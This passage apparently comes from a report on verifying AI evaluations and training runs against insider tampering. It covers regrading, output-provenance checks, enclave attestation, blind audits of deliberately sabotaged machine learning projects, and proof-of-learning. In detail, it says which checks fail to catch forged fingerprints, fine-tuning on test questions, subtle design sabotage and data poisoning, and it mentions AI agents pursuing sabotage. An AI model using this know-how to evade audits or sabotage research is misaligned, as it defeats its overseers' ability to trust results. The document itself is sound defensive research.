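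LMArena's criticism of the simulation seems right. When the versions differ in quality, part of the score gain from picking the best one comes from choosing a better model. The rest is luck, and only fresh votes remove it. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

Most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions and never get fresh votes. Picking the best of 27 equally good versions on the same 198 questions could raise the score by up to about six points, though probably less, because versions of one model tend to fail the same questions. Repeating the test would remove only the luck from randomness in the model's answers, and the winner would still be the version that happened to suit those questions. Checking the winning run won't expose the selection either, because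 its score is real, so a reviewer has to know how many versions the laboratory tested.

### Marking the answers again and repeating the questions

If the laboratory has kept the model's answers, a colleague can mark them again and count the correct ones. This takes minutes for most benchmarks and should catch anyone who changed a number on its way into the results table. The colleague needs a separate copy of the grader, the program that marks the answers, because an altered grader will repeat the false score. An independently written grader would be better, because it could also catch accidental bugs like the one that Reflection 70B's developers blamed for their inflated results.

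Many graders are now language models, which makes marking less exact. In a pilot study, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that on some tasks AI judges changed their scores when told which model had written an answer. It proposes hiding the model's name and using a commit-and-reveal scheme, in which participants publish a hash of their results before the names are revealed, so that nobody can adjust the results afterwards. A laboratory can easily hide the names. However, an insider who writes the instructions for an AI judge could still make it too generous, and a second marking with the same instructions would agree with the first.

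Marking again also fails to detect tampering if somebody has replaced the answers. An insider could, for example, raise a score from 131 to 141 by swapping ten wrong answers for right ones. If a colleague then reruns the model on 50 of the 198 questions, chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one question whose answer was swapped.

Recognising the swapped answers is harder. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so rerunning the questions turns some right answers into wrong ones even without tampering. If this happens to one right answer in ten, the 50 questions will produce three or four such changes, and the two or three swapped answers in the sample will hardly stand out. Comparing only the total scores is weaker still, because a score on 50 questions has a standard error of about six percentage points. Repeating every question several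 times would help, but while this takes little compute for short questions, it takes much more for tasks that occupy an agent for hours.

### Checking which model wrote the answers

A more sensitive check tests, word by word, whether the named model would have written the stored text. This is difficult because the same model can produce different text from the same input, even with its random choices switched off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 repeats of one prompt produced 80 different outputs.

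DiFR measures how far the stored text departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have written. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, the software adds random noise to the scores, and the token with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always generates the same sequence. With the seed, a checker can repeat the process:

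1. Feed the question and the stored answer into the trusted copy, which can score every position at once and so works much faster than writing the answer.
2. Add the same noise and find the token that the trusted copy would have chosen at each position.
3. Subtract the total for the stored token from the total for the chosen one. The gap is zero if they are the same token, small if rounding tipped a close contest, and large if the model would hardly ever have written the stored token.
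4. Average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the averages from runs known to be honest.

In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. To test the method, they secretly changed how a model ran. When they compressed its parameters to 4-bit numbers, which reduces the computing resources a model needs but makes it slightly worse, DiFR needed 300 tokens to separate the altered model from the unaltered one almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.999). Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the basic version of the method could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the model's choices when the unaltered runs came from different types of processor. Either matching the hardware or giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this.

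The method needs the model's parameters, the seeds and the exact sampling procedure. Outsiders rarely have these, but a laboratory checking its own work can have them. It should check answers individually as well as together, since ten swapped answers could have too little effect on an average over 198 to be noticed. A long answer typed by a person would probably be easy to detect, but a single letter on a multiple-choice test provides much less evidence.

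*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a fingerprint that the computer saves as the model writes. Every 32 tokens, the computer records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer, compressed into 258 bytes. A checker later runs the text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. The method made no errors in tests with different models, altered instructions and reduced numerical precision. Ong and colleagues caution that small changes to the instructions and slight further training are much harder to detect.

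Karvonen and colleagues point out a gap that matters more for falsified results. An insider could write the right answers by hand, run them through the genuine model and save the fingerprints. Those fingerprints would match perfectly, because they show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. DiFR closes this gap by using the seed, provided that the insider cannot try thousands of seeds and keep the one with the best score.

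Slight further training is the bigger worry for both methods. An insider could train a copy of the model briefly on the test questions, run the benchmark on the copy and report the score under the original's name. Karvonen and colleagues did not test DiFR against this. Reproducing the outputs exactly would be a much stronger check, and Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this is often possible. Outputs were identical to the last bit when the processor type, software versions, number format, division of work between processors and batch size (how many requests the machine handled together) were all the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions stay fixed during an evaluation, so the main extra work is recording the batch size at each step. Any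 difference in the outputs then counts as a mismatch, so the check needs no threshold.

Checkers don't have to repeat a whole evaluation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model partly on computers its organisers did not control, used TOPLOC to check answers from those computers. Checking a random sample is enough to keep participants honest if they can't predict which answers will be checked and they lose their reward when they fail. The same approach should work on staff and agents, as long as someone else chooses the sample.

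Outsiders who can only send questions to a model have weaker options. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sending a service the same short prompts many times and comparing the distribution of its one-token answers with that of a trusted copy. This method might have helped the testers who suspected that Reflection 70B's private server was passing their questions to Claude, but it provides no information about answers saved earlier.

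### Attested and mathematically proved evaluations

All these checks happen after the evaluation and rely on records that an insider may already have tampered with. An attested evaluation produces its evidence while it runs. It runs in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change it. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can then compare the signed hash with the hash of the approved software.

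*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used an enclave to tie a score to hashes of the model, the test questions and the grading code, all in one signed statement in a public log. Anyone who changed the score or swapped the model would need to forge the signature. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and was very slow. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor without an enclave. It also required compressing the model, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%.

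Newer graphics processors also have enclaves. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used such an enclave to run Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The enclave kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's parameters hidden from the evaluators. *Double Blind Evals* puts the computing overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia, which makes the chip. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

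An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer conspire against them. The protection was weaker in this trial because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators also agreed to proceed without inspecting some of Google's code, which remained secret. A laboratory worried about one dishonest employee gives up little by trusting Google or Nvidia, but a regulator worried about the laboratory itself should want an attestation from someone other than the laboratory.

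A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct while keeping its inputs secret, so using one would remove the need to trust a chip. But it is far too slow for this purpose, going by the figures Karvonen and colleagues cite. Proving a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, and 198 such answers would take about ten years.

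### Altered graders and leaked questions

Attestation and proofs can show which grader ran, but not whether it was fair. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) partly addresses this in a system for reviewing grant applications. Its attestation covers the AI judge's marking scheme and instructions, and the agency publishes their hashes in a log before reviewing starts, so an insider could not loosen the marking scheme undetected after seeing the results. An insider who loosened it before approval would still get a genuine certificate for an inflated score, so somebody has to read the marking scheme and mark a sample of answers by hand.

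No check on the evaluation itself can detect that a model saw the test questions in training. The model still produces the answers, the grader still grades them accurately, and an exact repetition still gives the same score. Such leaks are common and often accidental. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of them in about half of 31 models. Keeping the questions in an enclave prevents new leaks but doesn't undo earlier ones.

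The best way to check for leaked test questions is to write new ones of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If a model scores 80% on 198 old questions and 70% on 198 new ones, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 50. The new questions may simply be harder, so the laboratory should also give both sets to models that cannot have seen either. If those models also drop by ten points, the new questions are harder and the gap is not evidence of a leak.

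## Blind audits of sabotaged machine learning research

A score can pass all these checks and still support a false conclusion if somebody designed the experiment to fail. To detect that, an auditor has to read the code, logs and report and judge whether they justify the conclusion. In 2026, Redwood Research published two blind tests of how well auditors do this, hiding sabotaged projects among honest ones much as TransCelerate hid fake patients among real ones.

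### Sabotaged versions of published code

Gan, Bhatt and colleagues built *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (2026), also called ASMR-Bench, from the code of nine published machine learning projects. Gan prepared an honest version of each that reproduced one of its main findings, then made 11 sabotaged versions that produced a different finding. The description of the method in each project's paper had to stay the same, but the code could depart from it or handle unstated details badly.

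Three AI models and 31 people audited the projects. The people had two hours per project and could use AI assistants and a finished audit by GPT-5.2. Every auditor gave a probability of sabotage and listed five possible fixes, starting with the most likely. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.77 when it could run experiments. Its first fix was right for 42% of the sabotaged projects, and one of its five was right for 53%. The people were worse at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.68, but they located the flaws about as often. Their first fix was right for 38% of the sabotaged projects, and one of their five was right for 54%.

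Part of that gap may come from pooling different people's ratings. Suppose one auditor gives an honest project a 60% chance of being sabotaged and a sabotaged one 80%, while a more trusting auditor gives another such pair 20% and 40%. Both rank their own pair correctly, but the first auditor's honest project scores higher than the second's sabotaged one, so the pooled AUROC is only 0.75. Gan and colleagues found that people varied in this way much more than repeated audits by one model did. A laboratory could reduce the problem by having all its auditors rate the same few practice projects first.

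The models also had an unfair advantage because the projects were public. As Shenoy and colleagues point out, a model may have memorized the true finding during training. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) suggests that this matters. It tested 22 models on a related task, finding places where a paper's description and its code disagree, and most of the best models did worst on the newest papers, which were largely missing from their training data. A laboratory's unpublished projects would also be missing from that data.

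Gan and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage the projects. Auditors found its sabotage about as hard to distinguish from honest work (the best AUROC was 0.80) but much easier to repair. The best auditor's first fix was right 68% of the time.

### New projects sabotaged from start to finish

Shenoy and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using ten new research questions in AI safety. One researcher did each project honestly, then repeated nine of them with sabotage, including three that were sabotaged twice. The 12 sabotaged versions contained 33 planted flaws, 17 of them major. The researcher could interfere at any stage, including the choice of method, which Gan's rules had protected from tampering.

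Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of 90 minutes each. They had the final report, the code and results, a log of file changes and terminal commands, and two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. They could use any AI assistant released by 1 June 2026, and could rerun the code or try new experiments without a spending limit.

The auditors' AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. They may therefore have been unable to recognise sabotage at all, or they may have been as good at it as Gemini was in the earlier experiment. The median probability of sabotage they gave was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. Their probabilities had a slightly higher average squared error than if they had answered 50% every time.

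The table shows what would happen if a laboratory acted on these probabilities. The last column assumes that 1% of its projects are sabotaged:

| Flag a project if the auditor's probability is at least | Sabotaged projects flagged | Honest projects flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 22% | 20% | 1.1% |

Shenoy and colleagues calculate that in 10,000 projects, auditors using the 50% threshold would flag about 55 sabotaged ones and 3,435 honest ones. A flag would hardly change the laboratory's estimate of whether a project was sabotaged, and requiring more confidence from the auditor would not help. Auditors gave a sabotage probability of 90% or more to two sabotaged projects and no honest ones, but there were only 49 audits of honest projects, so the true false-positive rate at that level could still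 be about 6%.

The auditors also had trouble identifying specific flaws. Counting each flaw once for every person who audited its project, they had 155 chances to identify one. They succeeded fully in 27 (17%) and partly in 14. In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects, the auditor did not identify a major flaw, even partly. Across the 12 sabotaged projects, the auditors' suspicion was only weakly correlated (0.10) with how much the conclusion had changed.

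### AI auditors and combined audits

The strongest AI models did better than the people, although they could only read the records and could not run experiments. The last two columns give half credit for a partly identified flaw:

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified | Score for one audit | Score for two audits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17% | 22% | 34% |
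| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% | 33% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% | 37% | 45% |

None of these leads is statistically conclusive, because there were only ten research questions. Fable 5.1 fully identified 14 percentage points more of the flaws than people did, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −6 to 34. The comparison is also uneven. People learned the correct answer after every audit and could test their suspicions, but Astra and Fable 5.1 were newer than any assistant the people could use. Shenoy and colleagues developed the models' instructions on four of the ten questions, which might have inflated the models' scores. But when they excluded those four, Fable 5.1's AUROC rose to 0.79 and the people's fell to 0.51.

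Combining audits raised scores for all auditors, because different auditors found different flaws. The combined score credits each flaw with the best diagnosis in any of the audits. For people, it rose from 22% with one audit to 47% with all three to six audits of a project. Spreading the same working time over more people also seemed to help. On the major flaws, the reports of three people after 30 minutes each had a combined score of 39%, compared with 25% for one person's report after 90 minutes. Nobody assigned auditors to shorter or longer sessions, so this is only a hint about how to divide an audit budget.

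*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a similar gain in a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. Shenoy and colleagues' second AI audit probably helped because it used different instructions. One set told the model to examine a project from several angles, and the other told it to pursue the two or three issues most likely to matter. Changing the model added little beyond that. Fable 5.1 and Sol together scored 57% on the major flaws, while two Fable 5.1 audits with different instructions scored 56%.

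These scores assume that somebody can pick out the right diagnoses, which nobody has shown. Only 64 of the 259 fixes that people suggested for sabotaged projects matched a planted flaw. The auditors' confidence was a poor guide, with a median of 30% for the suggestions that matched and 20% for the rest. Litvak's best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and he did not check how many of the other comments were valid. A laboratory that combines five audits may get a list that contains most of the right answers but would take weeks to test.

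Across all their reports, the human and AI auditors failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws and missed five of the major ones entirely.

### Why bad designs are harder to find than coding errors

Gan and colleagues divided their sabotage into logic flaws, which are errors in code or mathematics, and design flaws, which are poor choices of settings, prompts or data. Gemini 3.1 Pro's five suggestions nearly always included the right fix for a logic flaw. For four of the design flaws, each auditor's five suggestions included the right fix less than 20% of the time.

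Coding errors are easier to spot than unsuitable datasets or settings because they usually contradict something close by. If a function is supposed to average all the scores but drops the last one, an auditor can see the conflict without knowing much about the research. An auditor can identify an unsuitable dataset or setting only by knowing what a better choice would have produced, which even experts often don't know. Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the results of six of the honest experiments before anyone ran them. Weighted by importance, about 40% of their answers were right, 28% partly right and 33% wrong. AI models did about as well.

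The best-detected major flaw in their experiment was a design flaw, a learning rate set much too low, but one of the project's own results conflicted with that choice. The researcher compared several learning rates late in the project, expecting the other flaws to hide any difference, but the results improved noticeably at a higher rate. All five auditors recognised the problem at least partly. None found the other two major flaws, a narrow choice of test cases and a poor measure of success, presumably because no result in the record conflicted with those.

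Omissions are even harder to catch. If the researcher never tries the method that would have worked, the auditor has to think of it. In one project, the major flaw was simply that such a method was missing, and one of four people noticed. Litvak's errors were too easy for the models until he began deleting information from the papers as well as altering it. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, for example, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the best, but no system flagged the deletion.

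The mismatches between papers and code that Baumgärtner and Gurevych studied show the same pattern. Models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step that the paper described, worse when the code did a step differently, and worst when the code did something important that the paper left out. An auditor can use the paper as a checklist, since the code should contain everything the paper describes. But code also contains many details that no paper needs to mention, and the auditor has to decide which of them matter. The best models found only 46.7% of the 92 real mismatches.

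Language models may also be poor at noticing omissions. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), they did badly at identifying what had been removed from a document. Models read by attention, a mechanism that relates each piece of text to other pieces, and a gap contains no text to relate. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the results substantially, which supports this explanation. But an auditor who knew where to put the placeholders would already have found the omission, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out in a study of AI-written medical notes. A more practical remedy is to list what should be present and check each item.

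Shenoy and colleagues included this remedy in one of their two sets of AI instructions. One copy of the model planned its own experiments before reading the researcher's methods, then compared its plans with what the researcher had done. Another listed 15 to 25 things that a rigorous version of the project would include. These precautions are sensible, but they did not reveal the five major flaws that nobody identified.

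### What auditors gain from the full record

Auditing looked much easier in two other experiments when the auditor had more than the final paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied AI systems that carry out a research project and write it up. The researchers looked for four bad practices: picking convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only favorable results. An AI auditor correctly judged whether a project had such a problem 51% of the time from the paper alone, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

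In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from an AI research system's report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. With the system's organised record of every step, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, which is lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

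In one test, eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had the record and an AI agent to search it found an average of 3.5 errors each. The four who had only the paper and its code averaged 0.25, or one error in total. The groups are tiny, and it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the record and how much from the agent.

Shenoy and colleagues' auditors also had detailed records and AI assistants but mostly failed, probably because the type of tampering was different. Queen and colleagues changed the report after the work was finished, so every false claim conflicted with a true number somewhere in the record. A good record exposes this kind of falsification. Shenoy and colleagues' saboteur could describe a badly designed experiment accurately, so reading more of the record did not help the auditor find the flaw.

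How a laboratory organises its records also affects what an audit catches. Queen and colleagues tried the same test on the records of two other AI research systems, and Sol missed more. In one case, the report no longer warned about using the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. Noticing this omission required connecting several separate experiments, and all three audits missed it, although the evidence was there.

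### Honest flaws that look like sabotage

Real research code contains bugs, abandoned ideas and odd choices that were not meant to deceive anyone. Gan and colleagues call these benign distractors. They make honest projects look suspicious, and in sabotaged projects they take up places on the auditor's list of five fixes.

Auditors dealt with distractors in opposite ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors were too suspicious and gave most projects a probability of sabotage above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to accept oddities as reasonable decisions, and usually stayed below 50% even when it listed the right fix. Similarly, one of Shenoy and colleagues' auditors correctly named a project's major flaw but rated sabotage as less likely than not. A laboratory that looked only at the overall probability would have missed that diagnosis.

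This problem makes the low false-positive rates in studies of AI peer review a misleading guide to false accusations in sabotage audits. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best AI reviewer caught 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, and the best on the machine learning papers caught 81%. On clean copies of the papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, but the study counted a criticism as false only if it was mistaken. By that measure, an auditor that reported a genuine error in an honest paper as sabotage would not have produced a false positive, even though it would have accused an innocent person.

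Mismatches between papers and code are also hard to interpret, because many have innocent causes. One person may write the paper and another the code, or somebody may simplify a description or update the code after submission. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the mismatches that models reported in 20 papers, 88% of GPT-5's reports and 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were valid, but they warn against treating such reports as evidence of bad faith.

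These auditors would therefore be more useful for suggesting repairs than for detecting sabotage, although Shenoy and colleagues could not say how many of the unmatched suggestions would have improved a project.

### Would a real saboteur be easier to catch?

Each Redwood experiment relied on one person's sabotage, so the results reflect the habits and skill of two people, and a third saboteur might be much better or worse. Shenoy and colleagues also treated the honest version of each project as correct. They think it was, but if an honest researcher made a mistake, some of the differences attributed to sabotage might be improvements.

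The saboteurs had advantages that a real insider would often lack. Gan could keep trying until the finding changed, and most first attempts failed because machine learning findings tend to stay the same when one setting changes. In the later study, the researcher already knew the honest result when carrying out the sabotage. For eight of the questions, the researcher had written down sabotage plans before running the honest version. The researcher abandoned the favourite plan in five of the ten resulting sabotaged projects, and seven of the ten included major flaws that the researcher devised only after seeing the honest result. An insider working on a new question would have to guess the true result and which change would hide it. Some attempts would have no effect, and others would produce strange results like those in the learning-rate comparison.

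This handicap does not apply to an insider who wants a promising method to look useless, because doing the work badly requires no prediction. Because honest results surprise experts so often, a laboratory can't treat a surprising result as strong evidence of tampering.

The study also made the saboteur's task harder than it would be in practice, because the researcher had to submit sabotaged work even when it seemed easy to catch. An insider could hand in an honest result and wait for a better opportunity. To estimate the effect, Shenoy and colleagues looked at the attacks that the researcher had rated hardest to detect before seeing any audits. No person or model even partly identified any flaw in the two hardest attacks, which covered three projects. People were no less suspicious of those projects, though, and their AUROC was 0.75, but with so few cases that figure could easily be luck.

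The auditors were not professional fraud investigators. They had 90 minutes to examine projects that took days or weeks, and no bonus for being right. Their AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.13 to 0.24, so it is unclear how much extra time would help. They did not visibly improve with practice, even though they learned the answer after each project and could have picked up the saboteur's habits. Shenoy and colleagues think that people with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better, but among the 15 auditors who described their backgrounds, experience had no clear relation to performance.

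The auditors also could not question the researcher. An interview might have revealed whether the researcher had a good reason for leaving out an obvious method, although a prepared saboteur would have an answer. The logs omitted the researcher's conversations with coding agents, which might have contained the reason. A laboratory auditing an AI agent could read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and in the OpenAI incident the agents stated their intentions openly in their reasoning. Shenoy and colleagues cite another 2026 study, *RSI Control*, in which access to agents' reasoning improved the detection of sabotage.

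The most promising aid that auditors lacked was an independent replication. They could rerun the researcher's code, and in 55% of the audits with a record of the tools used, they ran an experiment or reanalysed data. But rerunning a badly designed experiment produces the same misleading result. A second team given only the research question would make its own choices, and might well try the method that the saboteur had left out. Shenoy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a weaker AI model do this without seeing the original results, and then using its findings to audit the project. If the two versions disagreed, the auditor would know which choices to investigate first, though not which version had been sabotaged.

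## Checking a training run from its logs and by re-running parts of it

A second team can repeat a small experiment from scratch, but laboratories are unlikely to repeat a months-long training run just to check it. They can instead look for anomalies in the run log, which takes almost no effort, or repeat short stretches of the run and compare the results with the saved checkpoints. Runs go wrong so often without tampering that a log anomaly is weak evidence of it. Repeating a stretch gives much stronger evidence, but only about whether the run followed its recorded recipe.

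### What an honest log looks like

The company Gensyn has published an unusually full account of the training run that produced Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run took 80,957 steps on 48 processors over about a month. Engineering problems forced the team to restart it six times. A run on thousands of processors has far more parts that can fail, so a restart in its log is very weak evidence of tampering by itself.

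The log also includes the size of the gradient at every step. The median was 0.13, but 343 steps had gradients above 1, and two batches produced gradients of 5.8 and 6.9. The software skipped five steps after each of those two batches, as the team had programmed it to. Donaghy and colleagues think the isolated spikes came from unusual batches, such as highly repetitive text. A batch planted by an insider could also cause such a spike.

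Slow changes can be more serious than spikes. In an earlier attempt at the run, the gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. An accidental bug was giving one part of the model a gradient of exactly zero, and another part grew to compensate. A different bug pushed the gradient in the model's first block above 1,000 after about 2,000 steps. The team found the source by replacing suspected components one at a time until the problem disappeared. Both problems were visible in the log, but the curves would have looked the same if a saboteur had introduced the bugs deliberately.

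Training loss can rise while a model is still improving. Open-1B's average training loss rose from 2.56 after 150 billion tokens to 2.66 after 250 billion, which could be mistaken for damage. Over the same period, its loss on a fixed set of text that it never trained on fell from 2.65 to 2.61. The training loss had risen because some batches contained harder text than others. An investigator should therefore look first at the loss on fixed text, if the laboratory measured it.

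### Processors that make silent mistakes

A defective processor sometimes returns a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that such faults can cause brief spikes in the loss and gradient, and sometimes a lasting change in the model's parameters. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the parameters can drift towards a different solution while the loss stays about the same, so the log may not show the effect.

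How much harm a fault does depends heavily on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the training of two small language models. Among faults that occurred while a model was processing text, those that did lasting harm were mainly in the calculation of queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to. The researchers' safeguards kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

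Faulty hardware can therefore look like either an obvious attack or a subtle one. Altenbernd and colleagues limit the damage by repeating the latest training step whenever its result looks harmful. An investigator could also repeat the step, using a different machine. If the bad result disappears, the likely cause is a hardware fault, and if it comes back, the cause is probably in the code or data. This test would not distinguish a hardware fault from tampering by an insider who had corrupted the arithmetic on a single machine.

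### How much harm seed variation can hide

Honest runs with different random seeds differ even when the hardware works. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size differed only in their seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data.

Most runs were very consistent. Only two had scores more than two standard deviations from the average for models of their size, and they were also the only two with spikes in the loss. Nobody had tampered with either, but both were among the ten largest models, so a laboratory that investigated every outlier would have suspected the people behind two of its ten largest runs.

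Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for earlier warnings in the model's parameters. They calculated statistics such as the variance of the parameters at each checkpoint, then used software to sort the checkpoints into five typical stages of training. The two outliers left the normal sequence of stages long before their scores fell. However, a reliable prediction of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which time the laboratory would have used 84% of the computing budget, and this limits the method's usefulness for monitoring. The evidence for early warnings also comes from only two unusual runs.

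Comparing individual answers doesn't help much either. Models that differed only in their seeds agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models pick the same one 62.5% of the time. So two honestly trained models can have nearly the same score and still disagree on a large share of the questions.

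A laboratory can overcome this noise by training many models, if it can afford to. Suppose honest runs vary on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a suspicious piece of code may have lowered the score by 0.5 points. To find out, the laboratory trains one group of models with the suspicious code and one without. For a standard deviation σ and a loss of d points, the number of runs needed in each group is about

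n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. Here σ and d are equal, so n is 15.7, or 16 runs on each side. Detecting a loss of 0.25 points would take 63 runs on each side. A loss of one point would take about four, or slightly more because a standard deviation estimated from so few runs is uncertain.

A laboratory can train 32 small models, but it does a frontier run only once. Even if it knew exactly how untampered runs of that size would score, a single run that was 0.5 points worse would fall outside the usual 95% range only about 17% of the time. The score would have to drop by 1.4 points for an 80% chance of detection. In practice, the laboratory would have to estimate the untampered score from smaller models, which adds more error. The scores are therefore very unlikely to expose an insider who makes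 a frontier model slightly worse.

### Repeating a stretch of training

Repeating a whole run from a new random start would not show whether the original was tampered with. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs with different starting values end with different but equally valid parameters, so there is no correct answer to compare against. Re-running a few steps from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, should lead to the same parameters, apart from rounding errors.

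Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a method of verification:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples.
2. A verifier checks that the starting parameters look like random draws from the stated distribution.
3. The verifier picks the stretches in which the parameters moved farthest.
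4. The verifier repeats each of these from its first checkpoint and measures the distance between the result and the next saved checkpoint.
5. If the distance exceeds a set tolerance, the verifier rejects the record.

The tolerance is necessary because rounding errors grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured them in an image classifier, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models that different people trained independently. Repeating one step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the entire run of 78,000 steps with the same starting parameters, data order and settings gave an error of about 0.95, so rounding alone made the repeat almost as different as an unrelated model. With a checkpoint after each pass through the data (every 390 steps), the error stayed well below 1. Many developers already save that often, so the method need not take more storage.

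Jia and colleagues designed the method mainly to settle disputes over model ownership. A thief who copied a finished model would have no training record, and forging one was supposed to take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers found ways to forge records with less. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) attacked the method within months, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which Jia co-wrote, described further weaknesses. Some of the forgeries exploited the developer's freedom to choose the starting parameters and the data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making the method resistant to such attacks as an unsolved problem.

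An insider needs to hide only a single change in a genuine training history, which is easier than inventing a whole history, as a thief must. Checking only the stretches where the parameters moved farthest would be a poor defence against an insider who knew this rule and kept the change small.

### Tying the record to the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes proof-of-training-data, an approach to proving which data a model learned from. The first safeguard prevents the developer from choosing the starting parameters and data order. The developer hashes every training example, hashes the combined list together with one random number, and uses the result as the seed for the run. Changing a single character in one example would produce a completely different data order. Anyone claiming a false dataset would have to find one whose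 order fit the saved checkpoints, and there is no known efficient way to do that.

The second safeguard relies on the way models remember what they have just seen. For any training example, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

In an honest run, this figure jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example and then fades. Choi and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They needed to test only 1% of the examples. Both safeguards together would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for a training run, not counting any parts of the run that the verifier repeats.

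These tests exposed several kinds of false record. In records that joined checkpoints from two different runs, the model's memorization of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. Fake checkpoints made by blending real ones lacked the usual memorization of the data that had supposedly produced them. The tests could also detect when a run had skipped some of its declared data.

The memorisation test can't detect secret additions, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Repeating the affected stretch of training can reveal them. When Choi and colleagues added 5% extra data from a different source to one stretch, the repeat ended measurably far from the saved checkpoint. But they warn that a modest addition to a few stretches could escape detection, and that their method cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor. These are serious limitations for detecting insiders, who may need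 only a small number of documents to poison a model.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The model produces its training data as it learns, so nobody can fix the order of that data in advance.

### Making the repeat exact

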